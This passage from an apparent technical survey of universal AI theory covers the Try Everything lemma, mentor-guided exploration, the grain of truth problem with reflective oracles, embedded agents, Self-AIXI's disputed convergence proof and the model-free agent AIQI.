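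Suppose the agent has pulled a lever 999 times with bad results. A second environment behaves like the true one until the thousandth pull and then gives the maximum reward forever. If the agent never pulls the lever again, it sees the same percepts in both environments. In the second one, it could always achieve a value of 1 by pulling the lever once, but the value of the policy it follows stays below 1 by some margin. This contradicts strong optimality, so the agent must pull the lever a thousandth time and, by the same argument, infinitely often.

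The general version is called the Try Everything Lemma. It covers any deterministic plan that a program can compute, any number of steps $m$, and any situation that a program can recognize and that keeps recurring. With probability 1, the agent follows the plan for $m$ steps from that situation infinitely often. The proof handles longer plans one step at a time. The agent must take the first step infinitely often, and each time it has done so, the second step might be the one that leads to heaven, so it must also take the second step infinitely often.

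If each pull of the lever has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 pulls is about 1 in 22,000, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. The theorem's exact conclusion is that any given event, with probability 1, either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if no recognizable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan would have at least some fixed probability of causing the event within a fixed number of steps.

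Applying the theorem to the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated". They argue that an advanced agent in the real world must have lost much of its ability to act if it can no longer destroy itself. This is their interpretation, not part of the theorem. A guard rail can stop an agent from falling off a cliff without limiting it much, and a world that never had any traps satisfies the theorem trivially. The theorem also applies to good events, so the agent finds any lasting opportunity unless it loses access to it first.

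Cohen and colleagues state a similar theorem for weak optimality, restricted to situations that recur in a positive fraction of all steps. It appears to need a further condition when causing the event takes several steps that sacrifice reward. Suppose $\gamma=0.5$, a safe action always gives reward 0.9, action $a$ gives 0, and playing $b$ right after $a$ destroys the agent. Even if $a$ followed by $b$ led to heaven instead, starting the sequence would be worth only 0.5. An agent can therefore play $a$ less and less often and never follow it with $b$. Its value might fall short of the best possible just after each $a$, but weak optimality permits that. Such an agent would survive, although it could still destroy itself from nearly every step.

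### The demand behind the theorem

The lemma depends on requiring optimality in every computable environment. For each number of pulls, this class contains an environment in which the next pull leads to heaven, so no number of bad pulls can rule out that possibility. In a class where the lever always works the same way, enough bad pulls would rule it out.

A smaller class of hypotheses does not help if the first test is fatal. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, that jumping off a cliff kills the agent and that it leads to heaven. If the second is true, an agent that never jumps will always fall short of optimal behavior, so asymptotic optimality requires it to jump.

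Most people would say that the child was right, and so would a Bayesian who gave flying a low enough probability. So the theorem is a stronger argument against requiring asymptotic optimality than against exploring. An agent can still run experiments whose expected benefit exceeds their expected loss, as AIXI does. Cohen and colleagues give an example with $\gamma=0.9$ in which a safe action gives a reward of 1/2 and a risky one gives 0 until an unknown step, possibly never reached, and 1 from then on. The prior gives "never" probability 1/2 and step $i$ probability $\tfrac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$. At step 0, one try is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying. After a failed try at step 100, "never" has probability at least 102/103 and another try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying the risky action.

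From this point of view, the behavior that prevents AIXI from being asymptotically optimal looks sensible, but it is only as sensible as the prior. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI from trying harmless experiments, and a prior that favors flying would make it jump off the cliff.

### Learning from a mentor

An agent could aim to match a mentor instead of the best possible policy. Cohen and colleagues design an agent called Mentee that leaves its exploration to a mentor, such as a human. Mentee assigns weights to possible environments and to policies the mentor might be following. It is more likely to let the mentor choose the next action when it expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor's policy from the mentor's actions. When the mentor doesn't choose, Mentee takes the Bayes-optimal action.

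The guarantee requires a bounded horizon and finite-entropy priors that include the true environment and the mentor's policy $\pi^h$. With probability 1, the chance of deferring to the mentor then tends to zero, and Mentee's policy $\pi^M$ satisfies

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\big(V^{\pi^M}_\mu-V^{\pi^h}_\mu\big)\;\ge\;0 .$$

As with Inq, the agent has only a finite amount to learn, so its forecasts of what would happen under the mentor's policy and under its own become accurate. Since it chooses the policy with the highest estimated value, it can't keep doing worse than the mentor. It may do better, because the mentor may be far from optimal.

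However, this guarantee compares Mentee with the mentor starting from Mentee's own history. If Mentee walks into a trap, the mentor would do just as badly from there, so the inequality still holds. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, provided the mentor is safe, and that Mentee could destroy itself by generalizing poorly while exploiting.

An approximate version of Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where all the traps were, which is a favorable case for Mentee, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

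Plaut and colleagues prove a guarantee that accounts for traps. The agent and its mentor start in the same state, and regret is the difference between their expected total rewards, so an early disaster counts at every later step. The agent sees the current state and asks for help when that state is unlike any it knows. Both the regret and the number of requests grow more slowly than the number of time steps, even with infinitely many states, irreversible errors and no resets.

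This requires the next state to depend only on the current state and action, and the mentor's policy to come from a class simple enough to learn. It also assumes "local generalization", meaning that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states. This excludes cases such as a lever that is safe to pull 999 times, after which a nearly identical state requires a completely different action.

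The guaranteed convergence is also slow when states have many dimensions. With $n$ dimensions, the regret bound grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. For $n=10$, halving the bound on average regret per step takes about four million times as many steps.

In a simpler setting, with finitely many states and hypotheses, an agent can safely aim for more reward than its mentor gets. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent approaches optimal reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

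## When the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses

The convergence proofs for BayesExp, Thompson sampling, Inq and Mentee all require the agent's mixture to give positive weight to the true environment. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth in 1993. The condition fails in general when AIXI's environment contains a second AIXI, even though AIXI's class includes every environment that a program can express.

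### Two AIXIs in one world

When two AIXI agents interact, each is part of the other's environment. For that environment to be in AIXI's class, a program would have to approximate the other agent's choices from below. A program can approximate AIXI's mixture this way, but not the choices AIXI makes with it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that environments containing AIXI lie outside AIXI's class, so the theorem that its forecasts converge does not apply.

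The first agent's predictions can still converge when the theorem does not apply. If the second agent happens to repeat one action forever, some computable environment produces the same percepts, and the first agent learns to predict them. In other games, its predictions fail to converge.

Take matching pennies, in which two players each choose α or β in every round. Player 1 gets a reward of 1 if the choices match, and player 2 gets it if they differ. Suppose both players know the rules, have a discount factor of 0.1, break ties by a fixed rule and hold a universal mixture over the opponent's possible policies. Someone loses each round. Let $q$ be the probability that the loser gave to the move the opponent actually made. The loser's other action would have won with probability $q$, the chosen one could have won with probability at most $1-q$, and all later rounds together carry 10% of the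 weight. The choice can only have been optimal if

$$0.9\,q\;\le\;0.9\,(1-q)+0.1,$$

which means that $q$ is at most 5/9. But both players follow fixed rules, so the true probability of the move was 1. In every round, at least one player's forecast is therefore off by 0.44 or more, and at least one of them makes such errors infinitely often.

Adding the opponent's policy to the first player's hypotheses may not solve the problem, because it changes the first player's mixture and therefore its best policy, which may then be missing from the second player's hypotheses. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the Bayes-optimal policies for beliefs about that class. Hutter included it in his 2009 list of open problems.

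Small classes with this property are easy to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives a higher payoff in a single round but both players do better if both cooperate. For each $t$, the class contains the policy that cooperates until step $t$ or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. It also contains the policy that never defects first. Whatever a player believes about which of these policies the opponent follows, the best reply is also in the class. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the class no longer has this property.

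### Questions that programs can ask about themselves

If two players try to predict each other by simulation, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and so on, so neither finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this regress by giving all programs access to the same hypothetical device.

A query to a reflective oracle consists of a program $T$, an input $x$ and a threshold $p$. The program may toss coins and may consult the oracle itself. The question is whether $T$, given $x$, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If it is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

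This last rule prevents a paradox. Suppose $T$ queries the oracle about whether $T$ will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, then $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $1-q$ were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, and $T$ would never output 1. If $1-q$ were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, and $T$ would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so $q=1/2$. With a threshold of 0.7, the same argument gives $q=0.3$.

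The oracle also handles programs that may run forever without producing an output. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.5. In the strict version of the definition, its answer switches from yes to no at a single point between them, which a program can find by binary search. That point is used as the probability of a 1, and 0 gets the remaining probability. Every program with access to the oracle therefore defines a proper probability measure, and listing the programs lists these measures.

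Leike and colleagues construct an oracle, which the original existence proof did not do, by searching through tables of answers. A table at level $k$ answers the first $k$ queries with probabilities rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$. The search runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps to look for contradictions, extends the table if it finds none, and backtracks if no extension works. There are finitely many tables at each level, so every answer eventually settles. The oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program's guesses converge to its answers, but without any indication of when they are close.

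### Why the class contains its own best agents

The class of environments that programs can compute with a given reflective oracle includes every computable environment. Leike and colleagues show that a mixture over this class, once the oracle has filled in any missing probability, is also in the class and dominates every environment in it.

The next step is to find the best action under the mixture. A program with the oracle can estimate the value of each action to any precision, because discounting limits how much the distant future matters. But no estimate can show that two values are exactly equal, since the values of α and β could agree to a million digits and might still differ at the next.

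To choose between the two actions, the agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(1+V(\alpha)-V(\beta)\big)$$

and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If α is worth 0.6 and β is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are optimal. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore computable with the same oracle as the environments. If we combine a computable game with other agents of this kind, the result is one more environment in the class, and every agent has its grain of truth.

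Putnam's diagonal argument doesn't defeat this mixture. An environment can query the oracle on whether the mixture gives the next bit more than a 50% chance of being 1, and then output the less likely bit. This environment belongs to the class, so by Solomonoff's bound, with probability 1, the mixture's forecast is off by more than 1/2 only finitely many times. Any forecast other than 1/2 is off by more than 1/2, so from some step on the forecast must be exactly 1/2, and the environment's output is a random bit.

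### Learning an unknown game

A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by switching policies while the others keep theirs. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by doing so. With several agents, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so equilibrium is the natural counterpart of asymptotic optimality.

Leike and colleagues prove that asymptotically optimal agents converge to ε-Nash equilibria, even if they don't know the rules of the game or that other agents exist. The game and the policies must be computable with the same reflective oracle, and each policy must be asymptotically optimal in mean over the reflective class. Then, for every ε > 0, the probability that a given player's policy is within ε of a best reply tends to 1. This follows because the game and the other players together form an environment in the class, so each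 player's shortfall from the optimal value tends to zero in mean, and therefore in probability.

Thompson sampling satisfies the condition on the policies. Leike and colleagues use the limit-computable oracle to conclude that some limit-computable policies converge in this sense in every computable game. By contrast, optimal policies for the environments in AIXI's class need not be limit-computable.

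Bayes-optimal agents can fail in the same setting even though they too have a grain of truth. Suppose one agent in matching pennies repeats the sequence ααβ and the other always plays α. The first agent wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins a third. Either could win every round, the first by always playing α and the second by repeating ββα. But if each agent has a strong enough dogmatic prior against deviating, neither ever does, and play never approaches an equilibrium.

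Agents can also converge to an equilibrium with a poor outcome. Leike notes that two Thompson samplers may not end up cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium. Which equilibrium they reach depends on their priors and on chance. The agents also learn nothing about situations that never arise, so their strategies for those situations may be bad.

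### Bayesian players in a known game

Kalai and Lehrer's original theorem concerns players who know the rules, see one another's moves and repeat the same game forever. If they are Bayes-optimal and have a grain of truth, their play converges to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium without added exploration. The 2016 paper claimed that the reflective class satisfies the theorem's conditions. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that the paper did not prove this or construct the required class of policies. They supply both the proof and the class, and show that, contrary to the earlier paper's assumption, players don't need to know that their opponents are Bayesian.

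The theorem covers every computable repeated game. For every ε, with probability 1 there is a time after which play closely resembles that of an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if the players care mostly about the next round, they eventually choose α and β with nearly equal probability.

Knowing the rules removes the dogmatic fear in this game. Whatever a player believes about the opponent's next move, one of the two actions wins with probability at least 1/2 under that belief, so the player has no reason to settle for winning a third of the rounds. Unlike the two AIXIs, these players can also predict each other correctly, because the oracle randomizes when the two actions have exactly equal value, and a forecast of 50% is then correct.

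Such a result seems to contradict several impossibility theorems, including one by John Nachbar, but the reflective class fails one of the conditions in Nachbar's theorem. He proved that, in many repeated games, no class of policies can meet a set of conditions that includes learning to predict one's opponents and always having a nearly best reply. Another condition is that for every random policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that only takes actions to which the random policy gives at least some fixed probability. The reflective class fails this condition because it contains a policy that, at step $t$, does the opposite of what the $t$-th program would do, so every deterministic program eventually takes an action that this policy never would.

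Dean Foster and Peyton Young's objection is intuitively harder to dismiss. They add a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to the payoffs. Two actions then have exactly equal value with probability zero, so rational players never randomize, and in matching pennies they can't all predict one another. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and so can't include arbitrary real-valued changes. The oracle also affects the mixture, because its answers determine how programs that stall are completed, and those answers can make the two values exactly equal. The reply is mathematically sound, but it makes convergence in such games depend on a finely tuned coincidence that only the oracle can produce.

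The 2025 paper also states the claim about Thompson sampling more precisely. The proof that the oracle can compute the sampler requires prior weights that sum to exactly 1 and that a program can estimate to any precision. AIXI's weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ sum to less than 1, so an agent that used them would sometimes draw no environment. The paper leaves open how to make up the difference for such weights.

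All these results assume that the players share one oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and a policy computed with one need not belong to the class defined by another, so two agents with different oracles may be no better off than two AIXIs. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify for real agents. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. An agent alone in a computable environment doesn't face this problem, since every reflective class contains all the computable environments.

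### Agents inside the world they model

AIXI treats its actions as inputs that come from outside the environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. A real AI system is part of the physical world, which could damage or reprogram it. Researchers often say that AIXI fails as a model of such a system, and that simply applying Solomonoff's predictor jointly to actions and percepts would fail too. Wyeth and Hutter examine the second claim, which they say people usually assume without proof.

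Wyeth and Hutter's agent, joint AIXI, applies the mixture $M$ to the whole sequence of actions and percepts $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$ and uses the resulting percept forecasts to plan. The agent's own policy is not among the hypotheses, for the same reason that AIXI's is not. Wyeth and Hutter therefore let an adversary choose the actions and ask what the mixture can still learn.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the joint mixture can fail even in a very simple environment, where the reward at each step equals the action, 0 or 1. For some sequence of actions, the probability it assigns to the correct reward does not converge to 1. Unnormalized $M$ can fail on the same copying pattern, with free bits in place of the actions. AIXI's mixture $\xi$ avoids this failure because it takes the actions as given, and so dominates this environment whatever the agent does. The joint mixture therefore does not dominate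 $\xi$. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that $\xi$ does not dominate the joint mixture either.

Normalizing the joint mixture partly solves this problem. Its forecasts then converge to the truth in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the percepts never stop. Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to random environments, but the question is open.

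The negative result is weaker than the usual claim about joint AIXI. The agent picks its own actions and may never produce a sequence that causes the failure, so nobody knows whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. The theorems also do not cover an environment that overwrites the agent's policy, a worry the paper describes at the start.

Joint modeling also changes how an agent decides, because its own actions become evidence about the rest of the world. Each action raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a similar agent. It assigns a 40% probability to both cooperating, 40% to both defecting, and 10% to each of the two outcomes in which only one defects. Each agent gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0.

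If the agent conditions on its own cooperation, the other agent cooperates with probability 80%, so cooperating is worth 0.6. If it conditions on defecting, that probability falls to 20%, and defecting is worth 0.4. This reasoning is evidential decision theory, and it leads the agent to cooperate. An agent using causal decision theory would keep the other's chance of cooperating at 50% whatever it did itself. It would value cooperation at 0.375 and defection at 0.625, and would defect.

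Meulemans and colleagues build their framework on the evidential version. Their agents hold hypotheses about "universes", each of which describes the agent together with its surroundings. If the mixture dominates the true universe, its forecasts of both the percepts and the agent's own actions converge to the truth with probability 1. This basic convergence theorem follows directly from the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. The dominance condition is harder to check than usual because the true universe contains the agent's policy, which depends on the prior, so changing the prior can also change the universe it has to include.

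Like on-policy convergence for AIXI, the theorem does not establish what would happen after an action that the agent never takes. Meulemans and colleagues remark that their agents "end up living" in a high-reward universe, but the theorem does not establish this interpretation.

They also prove that agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how other agents' choices relate to its own. To supply the grain of truth, they extend reflective oracles to universes. They also prove that an alternative exists, the reflective universal inductor, which can predict universes whose agents use the same predictor. Finally, they prove that a simplicity prior over universes makes an agent's policy informative about its environment. For example, if two agents share a 1,000-bit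 program, a description of their universe needs to include it only once, so that universe gets far more weight than one whose agents run two unrelated programs of that length.

Other parts of the framework are proposals, including the choice of evidential over causal decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues defend this choice partly because it allows cooperation and partly because current machine-learning models also estimate conditional probabilities. They also suggest that the framework could become a "gold standard" for learning among several agents. Even the equilibrium theorem is weaker than it may appear, because an agent can respond optimally to its own beliefs while those beliefs are wrong about an action it never tries.

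### A truth that no hypothesis matches

A larger class of hypotheses includes more environments but still leaves others out. If the true environment has no weight and the mixture does not dominate it, the proofs for BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq no longer apply, because each relies on the true environment keeping a positive share of the weight.

The log-loss bound still holds, because it compares $\xi$ with each hypothesis and doesn't require any of them to be true. But it applies only to the actions the agent took, and may be too loose to be useful even for those. In the game between the two AIXIs, the hypothesis that the opponent tosses a fair coin has a log loss of one bit per round. The bound therefore allows each player a log loss of about one bit per round forever, although the opponent's moves follow a fixed rule and a player who knew that rule could win every time.

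The theorem about the normalized joint mixture goes a little further, since the mixture's forecasts can converge even if no hypothesis describes how the actions arise. The theorem still requires a deterministic, computable environment. Wyeth and Hutter have no convergence theorem for environments outside that class.

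## Self-predicting agents and the repair of a disputed proof

An agent can predict its own future actions instead of planning them. AIXI works out the best action at every future step, which is the part of its calculation that takes the most computation. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent called Self-AIXI that optimizes only its next action and predicts what it will do after that.

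Self-AIXI uses the usual mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture $\zeta$ over policies that the agent might be following. It takes the action $a$ that maximizes $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$, the expected value of taking $a$ after history $h$ and then acting as $\zeta$ predicts. Its choice becomes data for $\zeta$, so the agent learns to expect its own improvements and can improve on them again. The game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero do something similar when they train a network to predict the moves that their search finds.

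Catt and colleagues announce a proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, in the sense that the expected gap between $V^*_\xi$ and Self-AIXI's value under $\xi$ tends to zero along Self-AIXI's own history in every environment of the class. Even a complete proof would not show that Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal, since AIXI isn't. They chose this target because they consider asymptotic optimality too strong a demand.

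### The assumption about untaken actions

The proof first uses dominance to show that the agent's forecasts of its own actions are accurate along its own history, provided the class of policies in $\zeta$ contains Self-AIXI's policy. Choosing the best next action then gains almost nothing over acting as predicted, so the one-step gap $\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h,a)-V^\zeta_\xi(h)$ tends to zero in expectation.

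A small one-step gap doesn't imply a small overall gap, because reaching a better outcome may take several changes of action at once. Let $\Delta(h)=V^*_\xi(h)-V^\zeta_\xi(h)$ be the overall gap. If the expected one-step gap is below $\beta$, the expected overall gap is below $\beta$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected gap that remains after the worst next action. To finish the argument, Catt and colleagues assume that this last gap isn't much larger than the gap after the actions that the agent really takes:

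$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\sum_e\xi(e\mid h,a)\,\Delta(hae)\Big]\;\le\;(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big],\qquad 1+\alpha<\frac1\gamma .$$

They call a policy that meets this condition "sensible off-policy". For such a policy, the expected overall gap is below $\beta/(1-\gamma(1+\alpha))$, which is about 0.018 for $\gamma=0.9$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.001$. They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic classes.

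Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". In his example, suggested by a researcher who writes as Diffractor, an agent on an island could jump into the water and swim to a better island, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

Suppose staying gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Jumping gives 0, after which swimming gives 1 forever and sinking gives 0 forever. With $\gamma=0.9$, jumping and then swimming is worth 0.9, so AIXI jumps. If Self-AIXI assigns only a 30% probability to swimming once it is in the water, it values jumping at $0.9\times0.3=0.27$ and stays. It would swim if it jumped, since swimming is the better action there, but by staying it never gets the data that would correct its forecast.

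The one-step gap on the island is zero, but the overall gap is $0.9-0.5=0.4$. In the water, the gap between the best value and the value of the predicted behavior is $1-0.3=0.7$, which is 1.75 times the overall gap on the island. The condition allows a factor of at most 1.11, so it excludes the example, but it does not explain why a self-predicting agent would avoid it. The paper states the condition for the agent's actual policy, but the proof needs it for the predicted one. Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the condition holds for any combination of policy class and environment class.

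The other assumption, that the policy class contains Self-AIXI's own policy, was easier to justify. Catt and colleagues listed it as a limitation and gave no example of such a class. Wyeth and colleagues constructed one with a reflective oracle, provided that Self-AIXI may break ties at random. They also point out that a formula in the 2023 paper does not update the policy weights on the action under consideration, which was probably unintended.

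The 2023 paper also proves that Self-AIXI is self-optimizing when suitable reference policies exist, but this theorem too has an extra assumption. The behavior that the agent predicts for itself must already be nearly as valuable under $\xi$ as the reference policies. Catt and colleagues say they have not yet found an interesting class in which all the assumptions hold.

Wyeth tried to replace the off-policy condition with a more transparent one. His theorem assumed a deterministic environment and an agent that starts out nearly certain of the truth about that environment and its own decision rule. He later marked the proof as broken because the agent can still undervalue actions it doesn't take. He doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

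He also thinks an agent's uncertainty about itself can be useful. Suppose a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep entering those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. A self-predicting agent can learn that it malfunctions there and stay out. Making the agent assume it will follow its own plans would solve the island problem, but it would then keep entering the rooms as AIXI does.

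### Predicting the return directly

Kim and Lee's agent AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction, does without a model of the environment as well, and instead predicts how much reward will follow each available action. Many practical reinforcement learning systems are "model-free" in this sense, but before AIQI, every agent with a proof of optimality in general environments was model-based.

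The quantity AIQI predicts is the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps,

$$R_{t,H}=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

rounded down to a multiple of $1/M$. A Bayesian mixture of return-predictors gives a probability to each of the $M$ possible values, and their average is the estimate $\hat Q(h,a)$. With probability $1-\tau$ the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Otherwise it picks an action uniformly at random, and the exploration rate $\tau$ never changes.

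The agent doesn't know the return from step $t$ until it has received the reward of step $t+H-1$, so the latest $H-1$ returns are always incomplete. AIQI therefore uses $N$ mixtures in rotation, where $N\ge H$, and each one handles every $N$-th step. With $H=3$ and $N=5$, for example, the mixture for step 11 learns from the returns of steps 1 and 6. The return of step 6 covers steps 6 to 8, so it is complete before step 11.

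### From forecasts to near-optimality

The proof first shows that the return forecasts become accurate along AIQI's own history. It assumes that one return-predictor in each mixture is exactly right about the returns AIQI will get in the true environment $\nu$. The result then follows from dominance and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem.

So far this is only on-policy convergence, which AIXI has too. Constant exploration extends it to actions that the agent would not otherwise take. If there are $|\mathcal A|$ actions, AIQI takes each one with probability at least $\tau/|\mathcal A|$ at every step, so it carries out any given plan of $k$ steps with probability at least $(\tau/|\mathcal A|)^k$. A large error in the forecasts for that plan would therefore show up as an error in the forecasts for the agent's own behavior. If the latter error is at most $\beta$, the expected error for the plan is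 at most

$$2\beta\left(\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\tau}\right)^{k}.$$

With two actions and $\tau=0.001$, the factor multiplying $2\beta$ for a two-step plan is four million. But it stays the same forever while $\beta$ tends to zero, so the forecasts become accurate for every plan of a fixed length. (The proof for Thompson sampling used the same idea, with the chance of drawing a hypothesis in place of the chance of a random action.)

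The proof must apply this to plans that start now and end several steps ahead. The mixture used for the plan's last step must already have all its earlier returns, which is true only up to $N-H$ steps ahead, so the theorem requires $N > H$.

Next comes the one-step gap. Let $\pi$ be AIQI's policy and write

$$\delta_1(h)=\max_aQ^\pi_\nu(h,a)-V^\pi_\nu(h)$$

for what the agent could gain by choosing its next action perfectly and then continuing as AIQI. Since AIQI usually takes the action with the highest estimate, this gain is at most twice the largest error in its estimates, plus $2\tau$ for the random actions. The estimates also have a small permanent error from rounding and from ignoring rewards after $H$ steps. As printed, the lemma on the estimates seems to leave out a factor of $|\mathcal A|$ on this permanent error. That does no harm, because the later steps only need the bound for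 one action at a time.

What remains is to bound the whole gap, $\delta_\infty(h)=V^*_\nu(h)-V^\pi_\nu(h)$. Let $a'$ be the action after which the optimal policy has the largest advantage over AIQI. Kim and Lee show that

$$\delta_\infty(h)\;\le\;\delta_1(h)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_\infty(ha'e)\big].$$

Catt and colleagues had reached a similar inequality and needed their off-policy condition to bound the last term. Kim and Lee apply the inequality again to the last term, and then again, for $L$ steps:

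$$\delta_\infty(h)\;\le\;\gamma^L+\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\gamma^l\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_1(h_l)\big],$$

where $h_l$ is the history after $l$ of these actions. The unknown gap at the end of the chain is at most 1 and discounting shrinks it to $\gamma^L$. Everything else is a one-step gap along a plan of bounded length, and exploration has already made the forecasts for such plans accurate. So the proof never has to assume that the agent does about as well after untaken actions as after the ones it takes.

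On the island, an agent with $\tau=0.01$ and two actions jumps by accident about once in 200 steps. Once in the water, it swims unless another random action makes it sink, which has a probability of 0.5%. An agent that sinks still counts as optimal, as it would in any other trap.

### A tolerance of 0.1

AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning that with probability 1 its gap is eventually no larger than $\varepsilon$, up to an error that vanishes. The theorem says how to choose the parameters for a given tolerance:

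$$\tau\le\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10},\qquad M\ge\frac{10}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)},\qquad \gamma^H\le\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10},\qquad N\ge H+\log_\gamma\frac{\varepsilon}{5}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the agent must explore in at most one step in 1,000 and distinguish at least 1,000 levels of return. It needs a horizon of 66 steps and a period of at least 104, which lets the chain of inequalities run for 39 steps. The proof divides the tolerance equally among five sources of error.

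| Source of error | Setting | Bound on its contribution |
|---|---|---|
| End of the chain | $N=104$ | 0.016 |
| Rewards beyond the horizon | $H=66$ | 0.019 |
| Rounding of returns | $M=1000$ | 0.020 |
| Random actions | $\tau=0.001$ | 0.020 |
| Forecast error | enough experience | 0.020 |

Only the last contribution goes away with experience. The other four add up to about 0.075 and depend on parameters that the agent never changes, so the theorem gives ε-optimality, not exact optimality.

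Exploration can cause a real loss. Suppose the agent has two actions and gets a reward of 1 per step until it takes the wrong one, after which the reward is 0 forever. With $\tau=0.001$, AIQI takes the wrong action through exploration with probability 0.0005 at each step. Until that happens, its value is about 0.005 below the best possible, however long it has been learning.

Letting $\tau$ fall to zero would remove this loss, but the proof would fail. The factor $(|\mathcal A|/\tau)^k$ would grow without limit, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem gives no rate for $\beta$ that would show it shrinks fast enough to compensate. Inq avoids the problem by exploring according to how much it still expects to learn, which requires a model of the environment.

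The same factor makes the theorem nearly useless for predicting how long learning takes. With two actions and the parameters above, a plan of 39 steps may have a probability as low as $10^{-129}$. The proof's argument applies only once the forecast error $\beta$ along the agent's own path is below about $5\times10^{-130}$. AIQI may well learn much faster in practice, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

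### What the theorem still assumes

The theorem assumes a grain of truth, and this condition is more demanding for AIQI than for Inq. Inq's class only has to contain the true environment, while AIQI's has to contain the true distribution of returns, which depends on how AIQI acts and therefore on the class itself. Kim and Lee resolve this circularity with a reflective oracle. The class consists of all return-predictors computable with the oracle, and the environment must be computable with it too. As with Self-AIXI, the agent may have to break ties at random.

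The discount weights must also fall at least as fast as a geometric sequence. This keeps the effective horizon bounded, which Inq's theorem requires too.

Under the same conditions, AIQI is asymptotically ε-Bayes-optimal, so its value under the mixture $\xi$ is eventually within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. This is consistent with the result that AIXI, the Bayes-optimal agent, is not asymptotically optimal in some computable environments, because the comparison is made on AIQI's own history, where exploration has supplied data that AIXI might never have collected. Kim and Lee also extend the theorem to several agents. If each has a grain of truth about its surroundings, with probability 1 they all eventually play an ε-Nash equilibrium.

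Unlike AIXI, AIQI is not self-optimizing, so it can fail to learn good behavior from another policy's history. Kim and Lee prove this with a game played in short episodes. In a two-step version with $\gamma=0.5$, playing action 1 twice gives a reward of 1, playing action 1 and then another action gives 0, and starting with any other action gives 0.2. Suppose the policy that generates the history, after starting with action 1, repeats it only 10% of the time. Starting with action 1 then gives an average reward of 0.1, so AIQI learns to prefer the other actions, which give 0.2.

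At the start of each episode, AIQI is then at least 0.175 below the best possible value, and no amount of such data will help. An agent that models the environment can learn the rules from the same history and plan both steps itself. AIQI's guarantee therefore covers learning from its own experience but not from recordings of someone else's.

Kim and Lee's paper lists no journal or conference. They thank Wyeth for reading it carefully, but none of the titles of Wyeth's posts up to August 2026 indicate a reply to it. The main argument is short and each step is easy to follow, so an error would probably be easy to find, but an independent check would still be useful.

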